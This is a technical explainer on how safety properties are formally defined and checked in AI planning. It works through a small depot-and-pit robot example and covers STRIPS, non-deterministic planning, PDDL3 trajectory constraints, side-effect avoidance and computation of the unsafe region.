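# Formal safety properties in AI planning: how a plan is defined and checked as staying within safe states

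## Planning problems, state sequences and a small example

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out courses of action in advance. A program called a planner receives a model of a small world, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for actions that lead from the start to the goal. A safety property is a requirement on what happens along the way, for instance that a robot never falls into a pit or can always get back to its depot. The property is formal when it is defined exactly over the planner's model, so that a person or a program can prove or refute it for a given plan. Such a proof holds for every course of events that the model allows, but may not hold for those it leaves out.

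### States, actions and plans

Classical planning, the simplest setting, assumes that nothing changes unless the agent acts, that every action has exactly one result, and that the agent always knows the whole current situation. *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) gives typical definitions, which start from a finite set of facts, such as "the robot is at the depot". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set is false.

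An action *a* consists of three sets of facts: its precondition pre(*a*), its delete effects del(*a*) and its add effects add(*a*). The action is applicable in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, that is, when all the facts in its precondition are true there. Applying it produces the successor state

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Facts that the action neither adds nor deletes stay the same. Suppose a robot in a corridor C can walk to a place G. The action "walk" has the precondition {at-C}, deletes at-C and adds at-G. If the robot is also carrying a parcel, it still has the parcel on arrival, because "walk" does not delete that fact.

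Planning researchers call this notation STRIPS, after an early planning program. The Planning Domain Definition Language, in which most planners take their input, has a subset with the same add and delete lists, as *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains. Some versions, such as the one in *A Planning Compilation to Reason about Goal Achievement at Planning Time* (2025), also allow negative preconditions, which require a fact to be false. Without negative preconditions, an extra true fact can never block an action. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) infers from this that any action sequence leading from *s* to the goal also leads there from every state that contains *s*. However, a sequence that is safe from *s* may be unsafe from a state that contains *s*, because the specification may forbid one of the extra facts.

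A planning problem consists of the facts and actions (together, the planning domain), an initial state and a set of goal facts. A goal state is any state where all the goal facts are true. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state where it is taken, that leads from the initial state to a goal state. If actions have costs, a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest possible cost.

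A state is reachable if some applicable sequence of actions can produce it from the initial state. A dead end is a state from which no goal state is reachable. In classical planning, a complete plan never passes through a dead end because it reaches a goal state. This is no longer guaranteed when an action can have more than one outcome.

### Actions with several outcomes

A robot crossing a narrow ledge may get across or slip. In *FONDANT*, Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) model such an action with one precondition and several possible effects, each with its own add and delete lists. When the agent applies the action, one of these effects occurs, but the agent does not choose which, so the successor function returns a set of possible next states. This setting is usually called fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, because the agent cannot predict the outcome but sees it afterwards.

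Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), in *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Models*, point out that a fixed sequence of actions no longer suffices when an action can have more than one outcome. Nau (2025), in *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, gives an example from a harbour, where a machine unloads an item from a ship and then tries to park it. The item ends up in one of two parking areas or, if both are full, in a transit area. The next step is "deliver" from a parking area but "move" from the transit area, and nobody can know in advance which will be needed. The solution therefore has to be a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. Nau's first policy covers only one of the parking areas, so if the item ends up anywhere else, the machine has no instruction. His second covers every state that can arise and is certain to finish at a goal.

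A run is one sequence of states that can occur when an agent executes a plan or a policy. A policy for a non-deterministic problem generally has many runs, and its quality depends on how many of them succeed. Aminof and colleagues call a policy strong if it reaches the goal whatever the outcomes, and weak if it reaches the goal for some combination of outcomes.

Many problems have no strong policy because the agent may have to retry something. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a shopping agent whose attempt to put an item in the cart can fail because the item has just sold out, which sends the agent back to searching. Planners handle such loops with a fairness assumption: if the agent applies an action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome occurs infinitely often. The shopping agent then eventually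 succeeds, although the number of attempts, and so the worst-case cost, has no upper limit. Fairness helps guarantee that an agent reaches its goal but not that it avoids unsafe states, since a single bad outcome is enough to make a plan unsafe and endless repetition makes that outcome certain.

FOND models do not include probabilities. Nau says they may be left out because they are unavailable or because one wants a policy that works for all possible outcomes. Without probabilities, the model treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as one with an even chance. Adding them turns the problem into what Canonaco and colleagues identify as stochastic shortest-path planning, where expected cost is meaningful.

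### The depot example

The following problem is small enough to check by hand. A robot starts at depot D and has to reach G. The pit P is a fail state, meaning a state the specification forbids the robot to enter.

| State | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, depot (start) | corridor | 1 | C |
| D | ledge | 1 | L |
| C, corridor | walk | 5 | G |
| C | shortcut | 1 | K |
| K, locked room | wait | 1 | K |
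| L, ledge | back | 1 | D |
| L | cross | 1 | G (probability 0.95) or S (probability 0.05) |
| S, slope | slide | 0 | P |
| G, goal | stay | 0 | G |
| P, pit (fail state) | stay | 0 | P |

The planner must choose between two routes at D. Both reach G in two actions, so they tie on number of actions, but the corridor route costs 6 and the ledge route costs 2. The ledge route also costs 2 if the robot slides into the pit, because sliding is free. A planner that only minimises cost will therefore send the robot over the ledge, however its search is adjusted, so the problem must include avoiding the pit as a separate condition.

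C is a good state with a bad action available, since one step leads to the goal, G, and another leads to the locked room, K. K is a dead end, but the robot can wait there forever without coming near the pit, and each wait adds 1 to the cost. On the ledge, L, the danger comes from an action the robot could take, not from being there. The robot can still turn round, and the whole detour through L, D and C to G costs 8.

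The slope, S, is not a fail state, so no harm has occurred there yet, but its only action leads into the pit, P, which is both a fail state and a dead end. S and P make up the unsafe region, the states from which no policy can guarantee avoiding the fail state. The robot may safely stop at G.

The free "stay" actions at G and P make every run infinite, which gives "never" a clear meaning. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, add such loops to goal states and other terminal states so that a policy can go on avoiding failure indefinitely instead of stopping.

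The action "cross" succeeds 19 times in 20 when modelled with probabilities, while the FOND model keeps only its set of possible outcomes, {G, S}. Dropping the probabilities matters when computing policies backwards from the goal, as Aminof and colleagues do. For strong policies, the calculation starts with {G} and repeatedly adds states that have an action whose outcomes are all already in the set. This adds C through "walk", then D, then L, which can be added only through "back". For weak policies, one outcome in the set is enough, so the first step adds both C and L, with L added through "cross", and the next step adds D. Both calculations give {D, C, L, G} and exclude the dead ends K, S and P, but on the ledge, L, the strong policy uses "back" and the weak policy uses "cross".

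### Reachability and invariance

Two basic conditions apply to runs. A reachability condition requires the run to eventually enter a state of a given kind, such as one where the robot is at G. An invariance condition requires every state to satisfy some property, such as the robot not being in P. Neither condition implies the other. For example, a robot that takes the shortcut and then waits in K forever satisfies the invariance condition but never reaches its goal. An invariance condition must also specify whether it covers the states in one run, all reachable states, or only the goal-relevant states, which are those that matter to reaching the goal.

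The conditions differ in what a finite observation can settle. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard account. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state if the program stops, and a property as a set Φ of such sequences. Write σ for an infinite sequence and σᵢ for its first *i* states. Then Φ is a safety property if

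σ ∉ Φ implies that there is an *i* such that, for every infinite β, σᵢβ ∉ Φ.

Any violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "Never in P" is a safety property because once the robot has gone D, L, S, P, the condition has failed whatever comes next. Φ is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some infinite continuation β with αβ ∈ Φ. "Eventually at G" is a liveness property because even a robot that has shuttled between D and L a hundred times could still move to C and then to G. A finite run can therefore refute an invariance condition but cannot refute a reachability condition that has no time limit.

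In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) study a logic that gives partial observations the verdict true, false or unknown. The sequence D, C, G makes "eventually at G" true, but no finite sequence of states can make "never in P" true, so its verdict is always false or unknown. Some conditions, such as the requirement that every request eventually receives an answer, stay unknown whatever one observes. Adding a deadline to "eventually at G" turns it into a safety property. For example, "at G within three actions" is refuted if none of the first four states is G.

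These results concern an observer who sees states but has no map. Alpern and Schneider's β ranges over all sequences of states, including ones that no action could produce, such as one where a robot in K is at G a moment later. A planner has the map, so it can reject "eventually at G" as soon as the robot enters K, and "never in P" at S, one step before the pit. Dead ends and the unsafe region matter because they let the planner recognise a failure before it happens. This depends on the map being correct. If someone can open the locked room from outside, the verdict on K is wrong.

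The two conditions also need different proofs. The normal method for invariance is induction, as *Reactive Safety* (2011) notes, which means showing that the condition holds at the start and that no step can break it. For the policy "corridor, then walk", the condition "not in P" is too weak for this proof, because it is true at S and the next step breaks it. The stronger condition "at D, C or G" works, since each step of the policy stays within those three states and none of them is the pit. Induction can also prove facts about the whole domain. For example, exactly one of the seven position facts is true in every reachable state, because exactly one is true in the initial state and every action either replaces it with another or changes nothing. Without this restriction, the seven facts would allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, most of which put the robot in several places at once.

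A reachability proof needs a number that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever. For the same policy, the number of remaining actions works, since it is 2 at D, 1 at C and 0 at G.

A planning problem with a safety demand usually combines both conditions, as in "reach G, and do not enter P before then". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, including one of this form, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Schmalz and Jain convert an avoidance problem into a goal problem that an ordinary FOND planner can solve. They add an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action taken outside the fail states, and they turn fail states into traps. In the depot, waiting in K now leads either to K or to the artificial goal, so under fairness the robot eventually reaches the artificial goal. This is the correct result, because waiting avoids the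 pit. Sliding from S may still end in the trap, so S has no solution.

The literature defines "safe" in different ways. Schmalz and Jain call a policy safe if it never meets a fail state, so waiting in K is safe. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, call a policy safe if it never reaches a dead end, which makes waiting in K unsafe. It is also unsafe under Nau's definition, which requires that from every state the policy can lead to, at least one continuation ends at a goal. In the depot, these two goal-based definitions are stricter than Schmalz and Jain's because the pit is a dead end as well as a fail state. If the pit had a ladder up to G, a policy that reached G through the pit could be safe under Nau's definition but unsafe under Schmalz and Jain's.

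## Safety as a condition on the states a plan visits

On the plainest definition, a plan is safe if it reaches a goal state and no state on its run is a fail state. In *SLoSa* (2026), a project that trains small language models to plan for robots, the two parts have separate definitions. If a plan τ produces the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, with *g* as the goal condition and *c* as the safety constraints, then

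Goal(τ) ⇔ s_T ⊨ *g*

Safe(τ) ⇔ (s₀, s₁, …, s_T) ⊨ *c*,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Reaching the goal depends only on the last state, while safety depends on all of them.

In the depot, the plans "corridor, walk" and "ledge, back, corridor, walk" end in the same state, with the robot at G. If the specification forbids the robot to stand on the ledge, only "corridor, walk" is safe, but the plans cannot be distinguished by their final state because it doesn't record how the robot got there. A modeller can add that record to the state, for instance as a fact "has-been-on-ledge" that the action "ledge" makes true and no action makes false. The condition on the run then becomes a condition on the final state. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) does this with a danger counter that must still be zero at the end.

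### Trajectory constraints in PDDL3

In earlier versions of the Planning Domain Definition Language, goals applied only to a plan's final state. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) added constraints that a plan's whole sequence of states must satisfy for the plan to be valid. A modeller can write these constraints for one problem or for a whole domain. Gerevini and Long intended the domain-wide constraints for legal rules and operating procedures, which an agent is physically able to break but must not.

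Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, give exact conditions for a plan with states s₀, …, sₙ. The constraints most useful for safety are these, where ¬ means "not":

| Constraint | Condition | Example in the depot |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | for every *i*, sᵢ ⊨ φ | φ = ¬at-P: the robot never enters the pit |
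| at-most-once φ | for every *i*, if sᵢ ⊨ φ, then there is a *j* ≥ *i* such that φ is true in sᵢ, …, sⱼ and false in every later state | φ = at-L: the robot visits the ledge no more than once |
| sometime-before φ ψ | for every *i*, if sᵢ ⊨ φ, then there is a *j* < *i* with sⱼ ⊨ ψ | φ = at-G, ψ = at-C: the robot reaches G only after it has been in the corridor |

"At-most-once" counts unbroken stretches, so a robot that stays on the ledge for several steps has made one visit, while "ledge, back, ledge, cross" makes two. "Sometime-before" requires ψ strictly earlier than φ, so a problem in which φ is true at the start has no valid plan. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) gives a typical example of "always", the rule that no block may ever stand on a fragile block. PDDL3 also has "sometime φ", which requires φ in at least one state, and "sometime-after φ ψ", which requires ψ in the same state as φ or a later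 one.

A PDDL3 constraint can also be a preference. A plan that violates a preference is still valid, but the violation adds a penalty to its cost. Suppose the modeller makes "always ¬at-L" a preference with penalty *w*. The ledge route then costs 2 + *w* and the corridor route costs 6, so a cost-minimising planner chooses the ledge route whenever *w* is below 4. A safety condition that must never be violated therefore has to be a hard constraint.

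All of these constraints concern states. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2022) added constraints on actions, which suit rules about how the robot gets somewhere.

### Turning constraints into an ordinary planning problem

Many planners accept only a start state, a set of actions and a goal. They can still be used on a problem with constraints if a compiler first rewrites it as an equivalent problem without constraints. Bonassi and colleagues' compiler, TCORE, treats constraints differently depending on whether the rest of the plan can repair a violation. "Always", "at-most-once" and "sometime-before" are safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so a violation can't be repaired, and TCORE blocks the actions that would cause one. "Sometime" and "sometime-after" can be unmet partway through a plan and still be met by the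 end, so TCORE adds them to the goal.

To find out which actions to block, TCORE uses regression, which works out what must be true before an action for a formula φ to be true after it. The result, R(φ, *a*), comes from replacing every fact *f* in φ with

Γ_f(*a*) ∨ (*f* ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(*a*)).

Here Γ_f(*a*) is the condition under which action *a* makes *f* true, and Γ_¬f(*a*) is the condition under which *a* makes *f* false. The expression covers both ways *f* can be true after *a*. Either *a* makes *f* true, or *f* was already true and *a* does not make it false.

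For "always φ", TCORE gives each action *a* the extra precondition ¬R(¬φ, *a*), meaning that the action must not make φ false. In "always ¬at-P", for example, at-P means that the robot is in the pit. The action "slide" always puts the robot in the pit, so R(at-P, slide) is "true", the new precondition is "false", and no planner can use the action. "Walk" has no effect on at-P, so R(at-P, walk) is at-P and the new precondition is ¬at-P. TCORE can leave this precondition out because the earlier steps of the plan have already kept the robot out of the pit.

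"At-most-once" and "sometime-before" depend on the past, so TCORE adds facts that serve as memory. For "sometime-before at-G at-C", it adds a fact "seen-C", which the action "corridor" makes true, and makes "seen-C" a precondition of every action that takes the robot to G. Assuming "cross" always succeeds, the planner that only minimised cost previously chose the ledge route. It can no longer apply "cross" there, so it finds "corridor, walk" at cost 6. For "sometime φ", TCORE adds a memory fact that becomes true when φ does, and includes that fact in the new goal.

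Bonassi and colleagues prove that the compiled problem has a solution exactly when the original does. In their experiments, TCORE paired with an ordinary planner solved 311 of 416 problems from five domains, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. An older compiler based on temporal logic solved 235, and OPTIC, a planner that handles the constraints directly during its search, solved 228. Bonassi and colleagues built each problem from a plan that some planner had already found, so all 416 were solvable. The results are therefore weak evidence of how quickly these systems can establish that no safe plan exists, which safety engineers often want to know.

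In one domain, TCORE solved only 22 of 98 problems, while the older compiler solved 58. TCORE must first make a separate copy of every action for every combination of objects, a step called grounding, and it never finished this step on several of the problems. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an action that picks up a tower of two blocks, which needs one copy for each ordered pair of blocks. The paper presents two compilers that work on the general action descriptions instead. The compiled problems are orders of magnitude smaller, and planning with them is about as fast as before. The choice of compiler matters less on easier problems. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) compares seven methods on 30 problems with PDDL3 constraints, and TCORE and three others solved all of them.

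A simple ban may not need compilation. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where one formula must be false throughout the plan. A planner can discard any state where the formula is true, but it may still waste time on states that inevitably lead to one, such as the slope S. The paper's planner learns to recognise these states during its search, and it often outperformed both compilation and simple discarding.

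### Leaving things as they were

No plan can satisfy "always φ" if φ is false in the initial state. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed constraints that instead compare later states with the initial state. One of its examples is a program that, when told to reduce disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up.

Their main constraint is dont-disturb(φ). Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the *j*-th action, and let θ be any way of filling in the variables in φ with particular objects. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(φ) if, for every *j* and θ,

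W₀ ⊨ φθ implies Wⱼ ⊨ φθ.

The constraint dont-disturb(φ) requires every instance of φ that was true at the start to remain true after each action. Suppose φ is "this file is read-protected" and one file is already readable. Then "always φ" cannot be satisfied for all the files, but dont-disturb(φ) still protects the others and places no requirement on the readable one. A plan with no actions satisfies any set of dont-disturb constraints, so they can never contradict one another. Together they can still make the goal unreachable, and in that case Weld and Etzioni want the agent to refuse the order, because dont-disturb takes priority over the goal.

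The planner enforces the constraint as it builds a plan. Before adding an action, it works out when the action's effects would break a constraint. Suppose the constraint is that every file either still exists or is on tape. Deleting paper.tex breaks it unless paper.tex is on tape. When the planner finds a threat of this kind, it has four possible responses:

- disavow it, if the effect was already true in the initial state, so that the action does no new harm;
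- confront it, if the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, by making that condition false before the action;
- evade it, by making sure that another part of the constraint holds after the action;
- refuse to add the action, and look for another way to the goal.

The planner cannot disavow the deletion of paper.tex, because the file exists at the start, and it cannot confront the deletion, because there is no condition to make false. It can evade the harm by copying the file to tape first, or it can refuse. Checking each effect against each constraint takes little computation. The constraints' impact on the whole search is harder to predict, since blocked actions leave fewer options to examine but may force the planner to look for much longer plans.

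Dont-disturb is too strict for temporary changes. If the depot has a door that is shut at the start, dont-disturb(door-shut) prevents the robot from ever leaving. Weld and Etzioni therefore add restore(φ), which applies only after the last action, *n*:

W₀ ⊨ φθ implies (Wₙ ⊨ φθ or *g* ⊨ ¬φθ).

The robot may open the door if it shuts the door again before finishing. A goal that contradicts φ, such as an order to leave the door open, overrides the restore condition.

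Weld and Etzioni's planner gives the goal even more priority than this formula does. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds actions to clean up. If it cannot undo a change, it leaves the change in place, even when the goal did not require it. It may also choose a plan that leaves a permanent mess when another would have left none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they tried, because most actions there were reversible. They assume that the agent knows the complete initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. They call removing these assumptions the most important open problem.

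### Side effects on other agents

Someone still has to list what the agent must not disturb. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) ask what a planner should preserve when only the goal has been specified.

One way to define a safe plan is to require that it change as little as possible beyond its goal. A fact is a fluent side effect if its truth value differs between the start and end of the plan and the goal does not require the change. A fluent-preserving plan has the fewest such side effects. Unless someone supplies weights, all side effects count equally, so a moved chair counts as much as a broken vase.

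Klassen and colleagues' other answer is to judge a change by what it prevents others from doing. Suppose an agent *i* could have achieved some goal *h* from the initial state using its own actions. A plan has a goal side effect on *i* if *i* can no longer achieve *h* from the plan's final state. Given a list H of such pairs, with a weight *w* for each, the plan's score is

Σ *w*(*h*, *i*) over all pairs (*h*, *i*) in H where *i* can no longer achieve *h*,

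and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest score. If each weight is the probability that agent *i* acts next with goal *h*, the lowest score also gives the lowest probability of thwarting whoever comes next. Checking only what the planning agent itself can still do would not be enough, since a tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can get it back but a shorter one cannot.

Klassen and colleagues' main example is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, a raccoon wants to reach a fountain, and neither can enter an oily square. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals and scores 3. It can also clean up to three squares, and a plan that cleans the right ones scores 1. The raccoon can then reach the fountain, but not by the path it would have taken. They call this a policy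 side effect, meaning that another agent can still achieve its goal, but its old way of doing so no longer works.

The planner computes a goal-preserving plan by simulating the other agents. After the truck reaches the factory, the compiled problem saves a copy of the state. The planner then tries to achieve each goal in H using the actions of the agent that has that goal, restoring the saved state between attempts. Each goal it gives up on adds that goal's weight to the plan's cost. A plan with minimum total cost therefore begins with the truck's best plan.

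In the experiments, reducing the number of facts a plan changed did not reliably keep other goals achievable. In the truck problem, the fluent-preserving plan changed 13 facts, compared with 17 for the ordinary plan, but still blocked all three animal goals. In a problem about robots painting floor tiles, it reduced the changes from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Goal-preserving plans blocked one goal in the truck problem and none in the other eleven problems, although in seven of those the ordinary plan had not blocked any either. Planning took between 14 and 97 seconds, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning.

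Unlike dont-disturb, these definitions compare only the initial state with the final one, so a robot that blocks a fire exit for an hour and then clears it counts as having no side effects. The simulated agents also wait until the plan is finished, whereas real ones would be using the exit in the meantime. A planner can protect only what its model can express, and Klassen and colleagues point out that hand-written planning domains often lack the facts needed to describe side effects, such as whether a vase is broken.

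### Which states have to be safe

The conditions so far apply to one plan at a time. Whether a claim about a whole domain, such as "the robot never enters K", is true depends on which states it covers. This claim is false over all reachable states in the depot, because the robot can take the shortcut, but true over the states that valid plans visit, because K is a dead end.

Bernardini, Fagnani and Smith (2017), in *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains*, use the narrower set. They look for groups of facts of which at most one can be true at a time, such as the possible positions of a robot, and they require this to hold over

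S_r = {*s* : *s* occurs on the run of some valid plan}.

They call the members of S_r "reachable states". K is not in S_r, so "never in K" counts as an invariant under their definition, even though K is reachable in the usual sense. Anyone who takes "reachable" in the usual sense will think such a result guarantees more than it does.

A check can instead cover every reachable state from which the goal is still attainable. In classical planning, this is the same as the set of states that valid plans visit, because a sequence of actions from the start to *s* and another from *s* to the goal together form a valid plan through *s*. In the depot, if "cross" always succeeds, both sets contain D, C, L and G. The sets differ if only some plans count. The optimal plan visits D, L and G, so a check limited to optimal plans would not cover the corridor.

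The argument for a narrow set is that it avoids false alarms. In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) argue that reporting a violation that cannot occur in any plan that reaches the goal misleads designers into restricting a model that was fine. Using a narrow set is reasonable if the agent only ever executes complete plans for one known goal. It is risky if a person can take over the controls halfway, or if the same robot may later receive a different goal. If someone sends the robot to fetch a box from K, a valid plan now includes K, and the old guarantee no longer applies. If a problem has no valid plan, S_r is empty, and every claim about all states in S_r is vacuously true, including "the robot is always in the pit".

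### When outcomes are uncertain

When "cross" has both its outcomes again, a policy that takes "ledge" and then "cross" has two possible runs, either through D, L and G or through D, L, S and P. A check that examines only the runs that reach G would find that the robot never enters the pit, although one attempt in twenty ends there.

Better odds or a more careful policy would not change the verdict, because P is a dead end. Even a policy that fell into the pit 99 times out of 100 would pass. The restriction that prevents a false alarm about K also prevents the check from ever flagging P.

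| States under the check | Members | "Never in K" | "Never in P" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reachable states | D, C, K, L, S, G, P | false | false |
| States on runs that reach G | D, C, L, G | true | true |
| States the policy "ledge, cross" can visit | D, L, S, G, P | true | false |
| States the policy "corridor, walk" can visit | D, C, G | true | true |

For a policy, the check has to cover every state its runs can visit, including runs that fail. It then detects the fall from the ledge without rejecting "corridor, walk" over a shortcut it never takes.

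A planner can still use the set of states from which G is attainable if it also checks that no outcome of a chosen action leads outside that set. "Walk" passes this test, but "cross" fails because it can lead to S. In classical planning, a valid plan always passes, so using the narrow set does not hide any danger on the plan itself. The test also rejects "shortcut". If the only requirement is to avoid the pit, rejecting "shortcut" is too strict, and the set must also include K.

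## States from which failure can still be avoided

On the ledge, the action "cross" leads to either the goal or the slope, neither of which is the pit. A planner that rejects an action only when the next state could be a fail state will therefore let the robot cross. If the robot slips onto the slope, it can no longer avoid the pit.

### Looking one step ahead

Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023) use a check of this kind in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, which extends Tumato, a planner that translates a robot's specification into constraints and passes them to a general-purpose solver. Each action has one intended effect and may have alternative effects, such as the robot staying in the corridor because something blocks the workstation. Tumato uses only the intended effects to plan towards the goal, because a plan should not rely on an accident to succeed,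 but it checks safety against all the effects.

The user writes safety conditions as state rules, such as "the conveyor belt on the robot is off whenever the robot is in the corridor". Tumato then permits an action *a* in a state *s* under this condition:

allowed(*a*, *s*) ⇔ every possible effect of *a* in *s* satisfies all the state rules.

If the policy starts several actions at once, any of them might take effect first, so each has to pass the check separately. For example, Tumato rules out driving into the corridor while the robot is still switching the belt off. The computation is manageable for small models, taking two to three seconds for a factory robot with 32 states and 8 actions and about 75 seconds for a model with 2,688 states and 18 actions.

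Vermaelen and Holvoet illustrate the rule on a five-by-five grid. The 16 outer cells are unsafe, perhaps because they lie next to a staircase. The robot starts at the middle of the left side of the inner three-by-three square and has to reach the middle of the right side. Moving right from the start can end in any of three cells, all inside the inner square, so the rule permits it. The rule forbids moving right again from the two cells that the robot reaches only by accident, because a second accident could take it to an unsafe cell. Many cells have no permitted action.

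Suppose every move can drift one cell to either side, so that a move to the right may end diagonally above or below its target. In a corner of the inner square, each of the four moves can then end on an outer cell, so the rule permits none of them. In the centre it permits all four, but each can drift into a corner. The robot can therefore move right twice, passing the check both times, and end in a corner with no permitted move. If it cannot stand still, it was already in danger at the start. Finding this out takes three rounds of reasoning: the corners are unsafe, so the centre is unsafe, so the start is unsafe.

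Tumato guards against this by returning a policy only if it can find a permitted action for every state that obeys the rules. The robot can then always take another step without breaking the rules, so looking one step ahead is enough. This condition is much stricter than necessary, because a single cell without a permitted action leaves the robot without any policy, even if it never needs to go near that cell. For the grid, Vermaelen and Holvoet say that the user would have to add assumptions that exclude such cells. Tumato can then return a policy, but the assumptions are true only if the robot cannot drift into the excluded cells, and in the version above it can.

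Tumato's recovery is also limited to one step. If an outside force puts the robot in a state that breaks a rule, Tumato searches for a single action that is certain to restore safety. If there are several, it picks the one with the lowest cost or shortest duration. When recovery needs two steps, Tumato finds no solution and reports the state to the user. Vermaelen and Holvoet leave longer recoveries to future work.

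Looking two steps ahead would be enough to reject "cross" in the depot, but not if the slope had two stages. A planner that looks ahead any fixed number of steps would miss the failure if the slope were long enough. It therefore needs a check with no limit on the number of steps, which is possible because the number of states is finite.

### Computing the unsafe region

The unsafe region can be larger than the set of fail states. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, give the example of a car that is going too fast to brake, as opposed to one that has crashed. The crashed car is in a fail state. Both cars are in the unsafe region. With F as the set of fail states, Schmalz and Jain define the region as

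U = {*s* : for every policy π, some run of π from *s* enters F}.

The run that goes wrong may be a different one for each policy.

To compute U, they use a function V with the value 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. Here γ(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that action *a* can lead to from *s*:

V(*s*) = 1 if *s* ∈ F, and otherwise

V(*s*) = min over actions *a* of (max over *s*′ ∈ γ(*s*, *a*) of V(*s*′)).

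The maximum means that one unsafe outcome makes an action unsafe. The minimum means that one safe action makes a state safe.

The same equation describes a two-player game. One player picks the actions and tries to stay out of F for ever, while an opponent picks the outcomes and tries to force a visit to F. A state is safe exactly when the first player can win from it. Schmalz and Jain argue that letting the opponent pick outcomes freely is compatible with the fairness assumption, under which repeating an action eventually produces every outcome. The opponent has to reach a fail state in a finite number of steps, so it gains nothing from repeating one outcome for ever.

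More than one V can satisfy the equation. In the locked room K the only action is "wait", so the equation there is V(K) = V(K), which holds for both 0 and 1. In the depot, setting V to 1 everywhere satisfies the equation at every state, but would mean that no state is safe. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) attributes such extra solutions to cycles and proves that the smallest solution is the correct one. The paper computes it by starting from 0 and only raising values, so a state gets the value 1 only when that value can be traced back to a fail state.

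For the depot, the calculation starts with 1 at the pit and 0 everywhere else, and applies the equation to all states in each round:

| | D | C | K | L | S | G | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In round 1 the slope S gets the value 1, because its only action leads to the pit. In round 2 the action "cross" has the value 1, because S is one of its outcomes, but "back" still has the value 0. The ledge L takes the lower value, 0, and stays safe. No state's value changed in round 2, so the calculation has reached a fixed point and can stop. If "back" did not exist, L would become unsafe in round 2. The depot D would still be safe, since the robot can take the corridor.

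Once U is known, looking one step ahead is enough to avoid failure, provided that the check rejects every action with a possible outcome in U, not only those that can lead straight to a fail state. This works because every safe state has an action that passes the check, and all outcomes of that action are also safe states. Designers of shields, components that block an agent's unsafe actions, can use the same computation.

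Like the FOND model, V does not account for how likely an outcome is, so the result depends heavily on which outcomes the modeller includes. In an example from Cascioli and colleagues, a person crossing a road could be hit by a meteorite, and if the model includes that outcome, every crossing is unsafe. V also cannot be used to choose between actions inside U, because every state there has the value 1, whether failure is a small risk or certain. Cascioli and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee safe driving on an icy road, but that drivers there should still not run red lights.

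### Avoiding failure without losing the goal

K has the value 0 although it is a dead end, because V ignores the goal. The textbook notion of a safe solution requires instead that the agent can still reach a goal from wherever the policy leads. Nau (2022), in *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Domain Models*, states this exactly with two sets. The first, γ̂(*s*, π), contains every state that policy π can lead to from *s*, including *s* itself. The second, leaves(*s*, π), contains those of them for which π has no action, so that the agent stops there. With *s*₀ as the initial state and S_g as the set of goal states, a solution π is safe if

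for every *s* ∈ γ̂(*s*₀, π), leaves(*s*, π) ∩ S_g ≠ ∅.

Vermaelen and Holvoet point out that this differs from their own requirement, which is to reach the goal without breaking a safety rule on the way.

Nau divides safe solutions into two kinds, strong and strong cyclic. A strong policy can never revisit a state, so every run reaches a goal after a limited number of steps. A strong cyclic policy can revisit states, but it can always still reach a goal. Under the fairness assumption it eventually does, though there is no limit on how many steps it takes. Suppose a variant of "walk" sometimes leaves the robot in the corridor where it started. A policy that repeats "walk" until it works is strong cyclic but not strong.

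| Policy | Certain to avoid P | Certain to reach G | Certain to reach G under fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor, walk | yes | yes | yes |
| corridor, then the unreliable "walk" until it works | yes | no | yes |
| corridor, shortcut, then wait for ever | yes | no | no |
| ledge, back, ledge, back, and so on for ever | yes | no | no |
| ledge, cross | no | no | no |

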